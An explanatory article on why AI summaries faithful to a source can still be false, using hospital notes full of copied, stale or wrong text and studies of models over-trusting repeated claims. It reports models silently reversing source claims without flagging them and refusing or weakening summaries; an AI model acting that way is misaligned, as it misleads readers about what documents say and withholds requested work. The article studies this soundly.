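# Faithfulness of AI summaries when the source records are unreliable

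## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful, and how can a faithful summary be false?

In research on automatic summarisation, a summary is faithful if its source, the document or documents it condenses, supports every claim in it. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is correct. If a medical chart contains a false statement and a summary repeats it, the summary is faithful, but its reader comes away with a false belief. This matters because AI systems now summarise charts, case files, news and policy documents, many of which contain mistakes or outdated text, while most tests of these systems check only whether the summary matches the source.

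### Basic terms

The systems are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, using patterns learned in training from a very large body of text. Given a document and an instruction, a language model can write a summary, a shorter text that keeps the important content. When the material is too large to supply whole, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches for documents and then gives them to a model to answer from.

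In hospitals, the source material is usually the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital chart. It consists of free-text notes, which clinicians write day by day, and structured data such as drug orders and test results. The two can conflict because cancelling a drug order does not change the notes.

A claim is accurate if it agrees with the facts, whatever the source contains. A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that the source does not support. A source error is a false statement, outdated statement or omission that was in the record before any model processed it. Error propagation occurs when a source error passes into a summary, an answer or a later document. Hallucinations originate in the model and propagated errors originate in the record, so fixing one may not fix the other.

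Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's written-out reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over supplied passages, calls this "process faithfulness" and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the context. Here the word always means faithfulness to a source.

### The heparin example

Suppose a hospital patient is receiving heparin, a blood thinner used to prevent clots. On day 3 a doctor stops the drug. But earlier notes contain the line "continue heparin", and each day's author starts from the previous day's note, so the line stays in every note until day 7. A language model then summarises the notes and writes that the patient is on heparin. This claim is false, even though several notes support it, some of them only hours old.

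A reader who believes the summary may not ask whether the patient now needs some other protection against clots. *CDC Grand Rounds* (Streiff, Brady and colleagues, 2014) describes how a clot forms in a large vein, usually in the leg, and sometimes breaks loose, travels through the heart and blocks an artery that supplies the lungs. This blockage, called a pulmonary embolism, can be fatal.

A similar case occurred long before language models. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who entered a teaching hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy. In the last line of the admission note, the intern planned heparin injections, but nobody ordered them. A different team took over the next day, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note. That note was then copied forward on four consecutive days, with two senior doctors co-signing, and the woman went home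 without receiving any heparin. Two days later she came back with a pulmonary embolism. Staff discovered the omission only when they reviewed the medication record from her first stay. A summary of her notes could naturally have said that she was receiving heparin, which was false, whereas saying that heparin was part of her daily plan would have been both faithful and correct.

Whether the summary in the invented case is faithful depends on what the model received. If it received only the notes, the source fully supports the claim. If it also received the drug orders, the source supports the claim in one place and contradicts it in another, and it is unclear under the usual definitions whether the summary is faithful. Unless the text says otherwise, the example assumes the model received only the notes.

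### Four combinations

Faithfulness and accuracy are separate properties, so a claim can have both, only one, or neither. The table gives an example of each combination for a summary written on day 7.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The patient was on heparin on day 2." The notes support this, and it is correct. | "The patient is on heparin." The notes support this, but the drug stopped on day 3. |
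| **Unfaithful** | "The patient is no longer on heparin." No note supports this, but it is correct. | "The patient is on warfarin." No note mentions warfarin, another blood thinner, and the patient is not taking it. |

Both unfaithful claims are hallucinations by definition, including the true one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues class this answer as a hallucination, although it is true.

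They also give the opposite case. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 this was false, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because their definition also covers consistency with training data and the answer agrees with those data. As in the heparin example, the output matches an outdated record, which here is the training data.

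Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, explain why researchers can disagree about such cases. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three choices: a reference world that determines what counts as true, a view that determines which part of that world the model has access to, and a conflict policy that determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together, these choices determine whether each claim in an output is judged true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is judged false.

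For summarisation, Liu and colleagues set W to the source document, treat the document as complete and authoritative, and let no outside knowledge override it. With W set to the notes, T("the patient is on heparin") is true. With W set to the patient's actual treatment, it is false. The sentence and the model are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues remark that a model might therefore improve on tests of summary faithfulness while getting worse on factual accuracy. (Their definition is narrower than the one used here in one respect. A claim that W neither confirms nor contradicts comes out as unknown, and they do not count it as a hallucination.)

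### Where the distinction comes from

*Faithful to the Original* (2017) discussed a "faithfulness problem" in summarisation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues gave the standard statement of the difference between faithfulness and factuality, the field's usual word for accuracy, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They took 500 BBC news articles and collected one-sentence summaries of each from four systems and from the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked every span that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such span. The models were far weaker than today's, but the rate also held for the journalists, who routinely added background that the article lacked.

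Some of the additions were true. One article about the London mayoral election never gave the year, and a model correctly supplied 2016. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and reported "no consensus in the research community" on whether a summary may contain one. They thought it could, if the result is a better summary that is factual with respect to the document and background knowledge.

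To find out how often hallucinations were true, Maynez and colleagues ran a second round in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google. For the best of the four systems, 7.8% of summaries were unfaithful yet factual, though over 90% of its hallucinations were erroneous. The second round left out every summary that had passed the faithfulness check, so nobody tested whether a faithful summary was true. Annotators were also told that a summary contradicting its article was not factual. Under these rules, a faithful summary of a mistaken article could not show up as false, and a summary that corrected the article would have counted as an error. This was a reasonable simplification for BBC news, but it would be a poor one for records that are less reliable, such as hospital notes.

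Later work mostly kept the arrangement. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classifies names and other entities in a summary as factual or non-factual, but only when the source does not support them. Researchers also continued to use "factuality" in different senses. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted that some check it against world knowledge and others against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) still use the second sense in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, which reports gains in factuality on measures that compare a summary with its source. Readers therefore have to find out which sense a "factuality score" uses.

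Recent tests make the assumption more explicit. The scoring instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and they include no question about whether the claims are true. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) use labelling rules that assume the source and outside knowledge do not contradict each other, and they removed self-contradictory documents from their data. This was reasonable because they wanted to isolate the separate difficulty of sentences that need outside knowledge to verify, such as one that turns a golfer's "green jacket" into a Masters win. But their test would have excluded a chart with "continue heparin" in the notes and a stop in the orders.

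Some tests use false text on purpose. *aiXamine* (2025) describes one, FaithEval, in which part of the material contradicts common knowledge and a model earns credit for following it anyway. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model sticks to its source, but it would reward answers that a clinician could not rely on.

### Silent correction

A claim can be true but unfaithful to the source, which is most awkward when the model corrects a false statement in the source without saying so. The reader learns the right fact but is misled about what the document says, and can't tell from the summary that the document needs fixing.

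In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models depart from sources in this way. They built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair share a template and differ only in whether the claim agrees or conflicts with what models learned in training. Every model that had gone through the usual training for helpfulness and safety summarised the conflicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The failures included refusals and summaries that weakened the claim, as well as silent corrections. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the source's claim without flagging the change in 46.9% of cases on safety-related topics.

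Zahraei and colleagues hold that a summariser should report a disputed claim as written, but practitioners may want something else. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert reviewers thought it important that a summary not carry forward wrong information "if the source was wrong". A separate, open disclaimer can reduce this conflict, because Zahraei and colleagues still count a summary as faithful when it reports the claim and adds one. Such a disclaimer is one form of flag, a visible notice that a source statement may be wrong, outdated or contradicted.

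A model also has less basis for silently correcting a chart than an article about science. Its training can give it grounds for doubting a false claim about vaccines, but none for deciding whether a particular patient is on heparin today, so a model with only the notes that contain "no longer on heparin" would be guessing. A model that habitually overrides false sources will also override correct ones. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it was faithful on only 42.4% of the documents whose claims agreed with its training, in part because it treated correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect.

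### How much can faithfulness achieve?

A little arithmetic shows how far better faithfulness can reduce false claims. Take all the claims in a batch of summaries, and let h be the share that is unsupported and false. Suppose for now that every other claim has support in the source, so that the supported share is 1 − h. Let e be the share of supported claims that are false because the record is. Then:

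false share = h + (1 − h)e

Suppose 2% of a system's claims are false hallucinations (h) and 5% of its supported claims repeat a source error (e). Out of 1,000 claims, 20 would be false hallucinations and 49 of the other 980 would repeat a source error, so 69 claims, or 6.9%, would be false. A perfect faithfulness test would catch the 20 but pass the 49, giving the system a score of 98% while missing 71% of its false claims. Eliminating hallucinations would reduce the share of false claims only to 5%, while halving e and leaving h unchanged would reduce it to 4.45%.

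If each summary makes 20 claims, 6.9% of claims are false, and errors fall independently, about 76% of summaries contain at least one false claim. Even if the summaries were perfectly faithful, about 64% would still contain one. Real errors probably cluster in particular charts, which would lower both figures.

The formula leaves out claims that are unsupported but true. If these make up a share u, the false share becomes h + (1 − h − u)e. This is 6.75% when u = 3%, so the omission makes little difference at these values. However, a silent correction that happens to be right lowers both the false share and the faithfulness score.

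The value e is the error rate among the claims that reach the summary, which may differ from the rate in the record as a whole. If a model tends to pick out repeated statements, and false statements are often repeated, e will be higher than the error rate in a random sample of the chart. The formula also weights every false claim equally, whether it concerns a blood thinner or a visit date, and it does not count omissions. Measured values of h and e vary widely with the records, the models and the method of counting.

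Broad quality scores may miss the errors that e represents. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted unconfirmed diagnoses into records. These diagnoses passed into the summaries, nearly always still worded as possibilities, but document-level scores did not reflect the problem.

### Duplicated, stale and wrong sources

A source can be unreliable in three ways. The first is duplication, where text is copied from an earlier document into a later one, with or without small edits. In medicine this is also called copy-forward or note cloning, and it is common. In the 500 hospital admissions that *CARE* (2026) examined, 19.9% of sentences repeated earlier content from the same admission. Copying can make one person's observation look like several, though it doesn't make the observation false.

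A stale document was correct when it was written but no longer applies. Examples include superseded policies, old news reports, and medication lists from before a change of treatment.

A wrong document is one that was incorrect from the start. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published on PSNet, a US government agency's patient-safety site, describes a man whose chart had contained his wife's medical history for several years. She often came to the clinic with him, and someone had pasted her history into his record.

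These conditions can occur together. In another case, PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, a physician had probably pasted "PE", for pulmonary embolism, into a patient's past history by mistake, and later notes repeatedly carried it forward, although the patient had never had one. Both that entry and the heparin line were duplicated, but the PE entry was wrong from the start, while the heparin line is stale.

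Copying also gives stale text a new date. "Continue heparin" was correct before day 3, but by day 7 it appears in the most recent note in the chart, so a system that favors the newest document will still get it wrong. Comparing the note with the drug orders would reveal the error. The chart of the man with his wife's history may have no such entry, and a model that reads only that chart could find it consistent.

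## How much of a medical record is copied, out of date or wrong?

About half of the text in American hospital notes repeats earlier text, and researchers using quite different methods have found similar figures. Researchers know much less about how often the notes are out of date or wrong. Some counted errors per note and others per patient, and each method could detect only some kinds of mistake.

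### How a note is made

Text gets into a note in four main ways. The author can type or dictate it. A template can supply standard wording, such as a list of normal examination findings. The software can import data from elsewhere in the chart, such as the morning's blood results. Or the author can copy part or all of yesterday's note as the draft of today's.

Imported results are usually current, but copied text is at least as old as the note it came from. A doctor who leaves a template's standard findings in place may document an examination that nobody did.

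One case on PSNet involves a 38-year-old man who came to hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examination findings, including "moves all extremities", which the software had filled in from an earlier note. On day 9 a nurse wrote in the chart that he could not move either leg. A second scan, not done until day 13, showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck. The commentary on the case cites research in which senior doctors and trainees opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

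### Why clinicians copy

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one American academic centre. Their interviewees' main reason for copying text was to save time, but they also valued it for continuity between colleagues, and one called it "the backbone" of inpatient charting. Some thought copying made notes more accurate in places, because pasting a radiology report avoids retyping and dictation errors. All the interviewees accepted that copying can introduce errors, and many called it a "necessary evil".

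Payment rules are another cause. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026), Lee, Narayanan and colleagues spent six months observing surgeons at a teaching hospital. One surgeon had designed note templates around billing requirements, such as a minimum number of body systems to examine, and called the rules arbitrary. Another note said both that a patient's feeding tube was in place and that it had been removed. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) had recorded the removal in the plan but copied the rest from the previous day's note. The resident told the observers that checking and editing every time was "quite tedious".

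American payment rules changed in 2021 and 2023, and longer notes no longer earn more money. According to the PSNet commentary, clinicians then spent somewhat less time on documentation, but their notes kept getting longer. Either clinicians kept writing long notes out of habit, or billing was only part of the reason for them.

In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) blame duplication on the design of the software. Electronic charts kept the rule from paper charts that every visit and every author needs a separate document. A fact that stays true and important, such as an old operation, is soon followed by hundreds of newer notes and becomes hard to find unless someone copies it into the latest one. They therefore see duplication as a sensible response to a bad tool, and argue that banning it would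 scatter information across even more documents. Telephone notes already have this problem. They contain little repetition but average only 42 new words each, so a reader has to open many of them to learn much.

Steinkamp and colleagues inferred this motive from how common duplication is and from its concentration in notes that clinicians must update every day. They did not ask clinicians about it. Interviews by Corby and colleagues support the inference, though the participants were volunteers at a single institution. If they are right, clinicians repeat some statements because the next reader needs them and others because nobody deleted them, and a reader cannot tell which from the repetition alone.

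### How much text is copied

Steinkamp and colleagues analysed all 104 million notes that the Penn Medicine health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The notes covered almost 2 million patients and contained about 33 billion words. The researchers' program moved a ten-word window through each note, one word at a time. It counted all ten words as duplicates if the same sequence had occurred earlier in that note or in an earlier note on the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates. The share ranged from 30% to 70% in doctors' notes and approached 60% in the charts with the most notes.

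The method misses paraphrase, so it probably understates repetition, but it also counts template wording that nobody copied by hand. The 19.9% figure in *CARE* is lower partly because it counts sentences repeated within a single admission, whereas Steinkamp and colleagues searched all of a patient's earlier notes in their collection.

Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the same author and 45.9% from someone else. These figures trace text back only one step, because the program treated the most recent earlier note with the same words as the source. If one doctor writes a sentence and a second doctor copies it one day and again the next, the last copy counts as the second doctor's own text. The share of duplicated text that someone else first wrote could therefore be well above 45.9%.

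*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) used a hospital's logs from Epic, a widely used EHR system that records how each character entered a note, instead of text matching. Across 23,630 inpatient notes, the average note was 18% typed, 46% copied and 36% templated or imported. According to the study's conference abstract, *How Original*, residents typed only 11.8%. The 46% is close to 50.1% partly by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. Epic's log counts a radiology report pasted into a note for the first time as copied text, but the report may not match any earlier note.

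Other definitions give very different results. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, used a program to find sentences with no clinically relevant new information in the notes of 500 transplant patients. It classed 68% of inpatient and 61% of outpatient text as redundant. The program learned from human judgements, but four medical students who marked new information in the same notes agreed only 68% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also cite an early study of 167,076 notes, which required a run of 40 identical words and found copying in only 9% of notes.

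Copying has also increased, though by how much is uncertain. Steinkamp and colleagues report that duplicated text rose from 33.0% of the text in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Their collection begins in January 2015, so text that doctors copied from 2014 notes would have looked new, which probably exaggerates the rise. Penn's hospitals also switched EHR systems during the period. The trend does appear in data without these problems. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) used Epic's log for 60,127 notes from one medical intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of text in residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the typed share fell from 18% to 9%.

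The senior doctors on the same unit wrote much shorter notes, and the copied share of their notes did not change. Busy days explained little of the copying. When residents had more notes to write, each note was longer, but the copied share hardly changed (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). AI note-takers may eventually reverse the trend. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied text in AI-assisted emergency notes but did not test whether the notes were accurate.

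### How often is copied text wrong?

Grattan and colleagues also checked copied text for errors. They randomly selected 15 notes written by residents from each month of 2022, 180 in all, and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. A reviewer used Epic to highlight the copied text and mask everything else, then compared each copied passage, wherever possible, with data from outside the note: laboratory results, imaging reports, signed orders, specialists' recommendations and the medication administration record, which logs the drugs a patient receives. The reviewer recorded an error if the passage conflicted with these data from the 24 hours before the note's final edit.

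The review found 521 errors in 173 notes, an average of three per note. Of those notes, 149 (86%) had at least one error. Grattan and colleagues sorted the errors into three types.

| Type | Errors | Example | Evidence against the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The plan does not mention ampicillin, an antibiotic | The medication record shows an order for it every four hours |
| Commission | 143 | "Holding quetiapine", a sedating drug | The medication record shows the patient still receiving it |
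| Temporal | 58 | Blood oxygen has improved and the team is stopping dobutamine, a heart drug | Oxygen later fell and the team restarted the drug |

These types do not separate stale text from wrong text. Grattan and colleagues give as an example of commission a note with "continue heparin" when the medication record shows that the heparin has stopped, which is the stale line from the running example. They also class "No new imaging" as a commission error, although the note's author had copied it from a note two days old and the patient had had two scans since then. The 58 temporal errors are therefore only part of the stale text, and perhaps a small part.

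Omissions made up 61% of the total. They matter to patients, and a summary of a note that leaves out ampicillin will probably leave it out too. But only the other 201 errors, about 1.2 per note, could pass into a summary as false claims. The number of omissions may also be too high, because the reviewer saw only copied text and could have counted a drug as missing when the resident had typed it elsewhere in the note.

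There is little evidence that copying caused these errors. Temporal errors became more frequent as the copied share rose, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and omissions and commissions showed no relationship with copying. Temporal errors also increased slightly with the time the patient had spent in hospital, which makes sense because a copied statement has longer to go out of date. Nobody checked the typed text, so the study can't show that copied text is less reliable than typed text.

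One reviewer judged all 173 notes, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The patients were all in one hospital's intensive care unit, where treatment changes by the hour, and notes on stable patients may go out of date more slowly. Grattan and colleagues point out that their error count could be too low or too high. Many statements, such as what a patient reported feeling, could not be checked against anything, so errors in them went uncounted. An order placed at about the time the doctor finished the note could also make a correct note look wrong. The study did not assess whether any of the errors affected care.

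The reference standard is also imperfect because a medication record shows what the patient received, which may differ from what the team intended. "Holding quetiapine" in a note could be left over from an earlier day, or it could be a real decision that nobody carried out. In the second case, the note is wrong about the treatment but is the only evidence that something went wrong. The same thing happened to the woman in Hersh's case, whose team planned heparin that nobody ordered.

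### What patients notice

Checking a record against the last 24 hours of data would rarely expose a false diagnosis from years ago. Patients might spot the error, because they generally know which operations they have had and which drugs they take.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their outpatient notes online. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% found something they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling or typing errors. Of those who found a mistake, 42.3% called the worst one somewhat or very serious, or about 9% of all the readers.

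Bell and colleagues could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. Most common were mistakes in diagnoses (98) and medical history (85), followed by medications or allergies (50). Twenty-three patients had found somebody else's information in their notes. One patient's notes listed a lung cancer the patient had never had. In another patient's notes, a doctor had recorded ductal carcinoma in situ, an early and non-invasive breast cancer, as "disseminated cancer", and a second doctor offered condolences.

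Bell and colleagues did not check the mistakes patients reported against the charts. Some may be disagreements, such as a patient rejecting a correct diagnosis. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Patients would also miss many real errors, such as a wrong ventilator setting or a laboratory value from the wrong day. Bell and colleagues accept that the true rate could be higher or lower.

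The results suggest that the survey measured how well people spot mistakes as much as how many mistakes their notes contain. Among people who had read one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. Respondents who worked in health care were also more likely to report one than those who did not (30.9% compared with 19.4%). Their charts are unlikely to be that much worse than everyone else's, so they probably know better what to look for.

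Healthwatch's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports a poll of 1,800 adults in England, 23% of whom had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their records. Of those who had noticed a problem, 9% had found a condition they did not have, which is about 2% of everyone polled. Missing details were more common, but the NHS App usually shows only a summary of the family doctor's record going back to November 2023, so some of the "missing" history may be in the record but not visible in the app. Younger people were more likely to have noticed a problem, with 33% of those aged 18 to 24 reporting one compared with 17% of those over 65. The American survey by Bell and colleagues found the reverse, with shares of 11% for younger people and 23% for older people. Healthwatch could not say whether younger people's records are worse or younger people are more aware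 of their records.

The share of patients who report errors also depends on how the question is worded. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (Freise, Neves and colleagues, 2021) asked users of a London portal only about errors they had noticed that day, and 12.4% of 210 responses reported one. More than a quarter of the responses also mentioned trouble understanding the record, which limits the errors a patient can catch. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (2024), the share of mental health patients who had found errors ranged from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden. True error rates may also differ between countries, but these surveys can't separate that from differences in what patients read, understand and dispute.

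### How a false entry becomes established

An error that survives its first few days can last for years. PSNet describes a man whose chart contained his wife's medical history. He was moving to another state and asked for a copy of his records. A physician new to the practice reviewed the file before it went out and found "h/o C section followed by hysterectomy" in the problem list, the chart's running list of a patient's conditions. A detailed gynaecological history accompanied it. None of the clinicians who had treated him for high blood pressure and diabetes over the years had removed either entry.

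The commentary offers two explanations. An earlier physician may have mistakenly entered the wife's history in her husband's problem list and then pulled it into later notes. Or the physician may have pasted it from her record into one of the husband's notes and copied that note forward. Either way, each new document would have agreed with the previous one because the history was carried over from it.

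This error was also unusually easy to recognise. A new doctor would have little reason to question a false entry for asthma or a penicillin allergy in a 56-year-old man's chart. Zhang and colleagues mention a case in which doctors in several departments repeated the same incorrect reference to a gastroenterologist over seven years.

Even people who recognise an error often leave it in place. One surgeon told Lee and colleagues about reading in a note that a patient's wound had been closed with staples. The surgeon knew this was false and guessed that the line came from another pre-formatted note, but had no time to correct it and did not tell the author. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (2023), a national survey in Sweden, about four in ten patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

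Reporting an error may not help patients much either. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, studied a feature in one Swedish region that let patients attach comments to their notes for staff to see. About a third of 1,655 comments concerned perceived inaccuracies, such as "It's the left foot, not the right". Staff had no legal duty to read the comments, and the original note did not change. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that an error can spread until there are too many copies to correct, because clinicians have no way to mark a statement as erroneous across the chart. Software could remove repeated passages before a model reads the record, but one copy of the error would remain.

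### What share of statements is false?

None of these figures is an error rate for individual statements, which we would need to estimate e, the share of a summary's supported claims that are false because the record is false. Grattan and colleagues' 86% is a share of notes, and Bell and colleagues' 21.1% is a share of patients. In *Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record*, a plan for a systematic review, Kharko, Hägglund and colleagues (2025) state that it is unknown how common record errors are. They decided against pooling the existing results statistically, partly because researchers report frequency in such different ways.

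The estimated error rate depends heavily on which statements are counted. The notes in the Oregon review had a median length of 11,494 characters, of which 55% was copied. At six characters to a word, that is about 1,050 copied words, or 105 statements if each takes ten words. With 1.2 false statements per note, the error rate would be only about 1%, even though 86% of the notes contained an error of some kind. However, the reviewer could check only statements that had a counterpart in the drug, test or order data. If a quarter of the statements had one, the error rate among those would be above 4%. Both the ten words and the quarter are guesses, so these rates indicate only the rough scale.

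Copying makes the number of errors ambiguous. In the heparin example, the notes from day 4 to day 7 contain four false statements if every copy counts, and one if only distinct claims do. Besides a few days of intensive care, a whole chart can include decades of outpatient visits, letters from other hospitals and histories that patients gave from memory, most of which have no medication record to check them against. Researchers have compared notes with audio secretly recorded by actors posing as patients, and Bell and colleagues cite one such study in which doctors had documented findings that never occurred at the visit. A recording can show what happened in one appointment, but not whether a diagnosis from ten years earlier was right.

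## Do models treat copies of a claim as independent evidence?

Many models treat copies of a claim as independent evidence, although some recent ones can discount copies when the prompt identifies them. If one doctor writes "on heparin" in a patient's chart and nine others paste it into their notes, the ten notes provide about as much evidence as the first one alone. To a reader, they can look the same as notes from ten doctors who each checked the drug orders. About half the text in American hospital notes repeats earlier text, so a model that mistakes repetition for agreement will often trust a statement too much.

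### How much evidence is in a copy?

Suppose a note about heparin is right 65% of the time, whether or not the patient is on the drug, and a reader starts with even odds. A note saying the patient is on heparin is 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 times as likely if the patient is on it as if not, so the odds become 1.86 to 1, or a probability of 65%. Each further independent note that agrees multiplies the odds by the same ratio, so ten notes in total give odds of 488 to 1, or 99.8%.

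A doctor who pastes yesterday's note without checking it would repeat the heparin line whether or not the patient was still on the drug. The copy therefore doesn't change the odds, and one original with nine copies still gives a 65% probability that the patient is on heparin. A reader who treated all ten mentions as independent evidence would be 99.8% sure, but would be wrong about one time in three.

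Copying with some checking falls in between. If doctors delete a false line on 20% of days and never delete a true one, each new copy is weak evidence that the line is true, multiplying the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of k reports have pairwise correlation ρ, the reports count as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Ten reports count as ten when ρ = 0, 1.8 when ρ = 0.5, and one when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, no number of reports counts as more than two.

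Counting mentions also favours older statements, because they have had more time to be copied. In the heparin example, if a doctor typed "heparin stopped" once on day 3, four later copies of "continue heparin" would outnumber it.

Before language models, text-mining programs counted each copy of a phrase as a separate mention. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, ran some of these programs on the notes of kidney patients at a New York hospital. One program looked for medical terms by finding words that occur together more often than by chance. When it ran on all 8,557 notes, 36% of the word pairs it found came from three patients or fewer, compared with 1% when it ran on only each patient's last note. Five copies of a note signed "John Doe NP" (for nurse practitioner) were enough to make "Doe NP" look like a term.

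Cohen and colleagues also duplicated newspaper articles on purpose. The list of word pairs stayed the same when they doubled or tripled every article, but it changed when they repeated some sentences more often than others, as happens in charts.

### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Language models do not explicitly count mentions, so experiments are needed to find out whether repetition sways them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and products. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were plausible. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not use anything learned in training to choose between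 the descriptions.

Each model saw the two descriptions as tables and had to choose between answers A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to A, first without any sources and then with a source named for each table. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If answer A goes from 50% to 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports B, the preference for the government is 20 percentage points. Taking the difference removes any bias the model already had toward one answer. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel the effect of position.

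The models largely agreed on which sources to favor. Their combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, every model favoured them over the government, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 points. This could have been a sensible response to a majority. But when Schuster and colleagues put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government. And when they showed one user's table twice, with no second user at all, the shift was 30 points and every model again favoured the repeated answer. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number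 of people behind it. (People show a similar bias, known as the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate after they have seen it before.)

An instruction that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the bias but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then further trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, using a frozen copy of it as a teacher. They trained a second copy to answer prompts that contained the same table twice as the teacher answered them without the repetition. A smaller part of the training objective kept the second copy close to the teacher on prompts without repetition.

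In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, this and a prompt to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government (21.5 of 29.6 points). In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The test used kinds of source absent from the training data, so the model had learned more than a rule about particular sources. Nobody has shown that the remedy works on larger models or in free-form summaries.

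The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, also had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. Neither answer was correct, so the experiment measured bias but could not show how often repetition leads to errors.

### Reprinted news

News has the same problem as charts, because many outlets print the same story from a news agency or a shared owner. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many articles' copies. In a labelled sample of 150 matching pairs, 27 were false matches that shared only standard wording, such as login pages, but removing such wording before the comparison hardly changed the 18.9%.

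Metales and colleagues then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. Each model saw a claim in one or more reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words | Ten identical reports |
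|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

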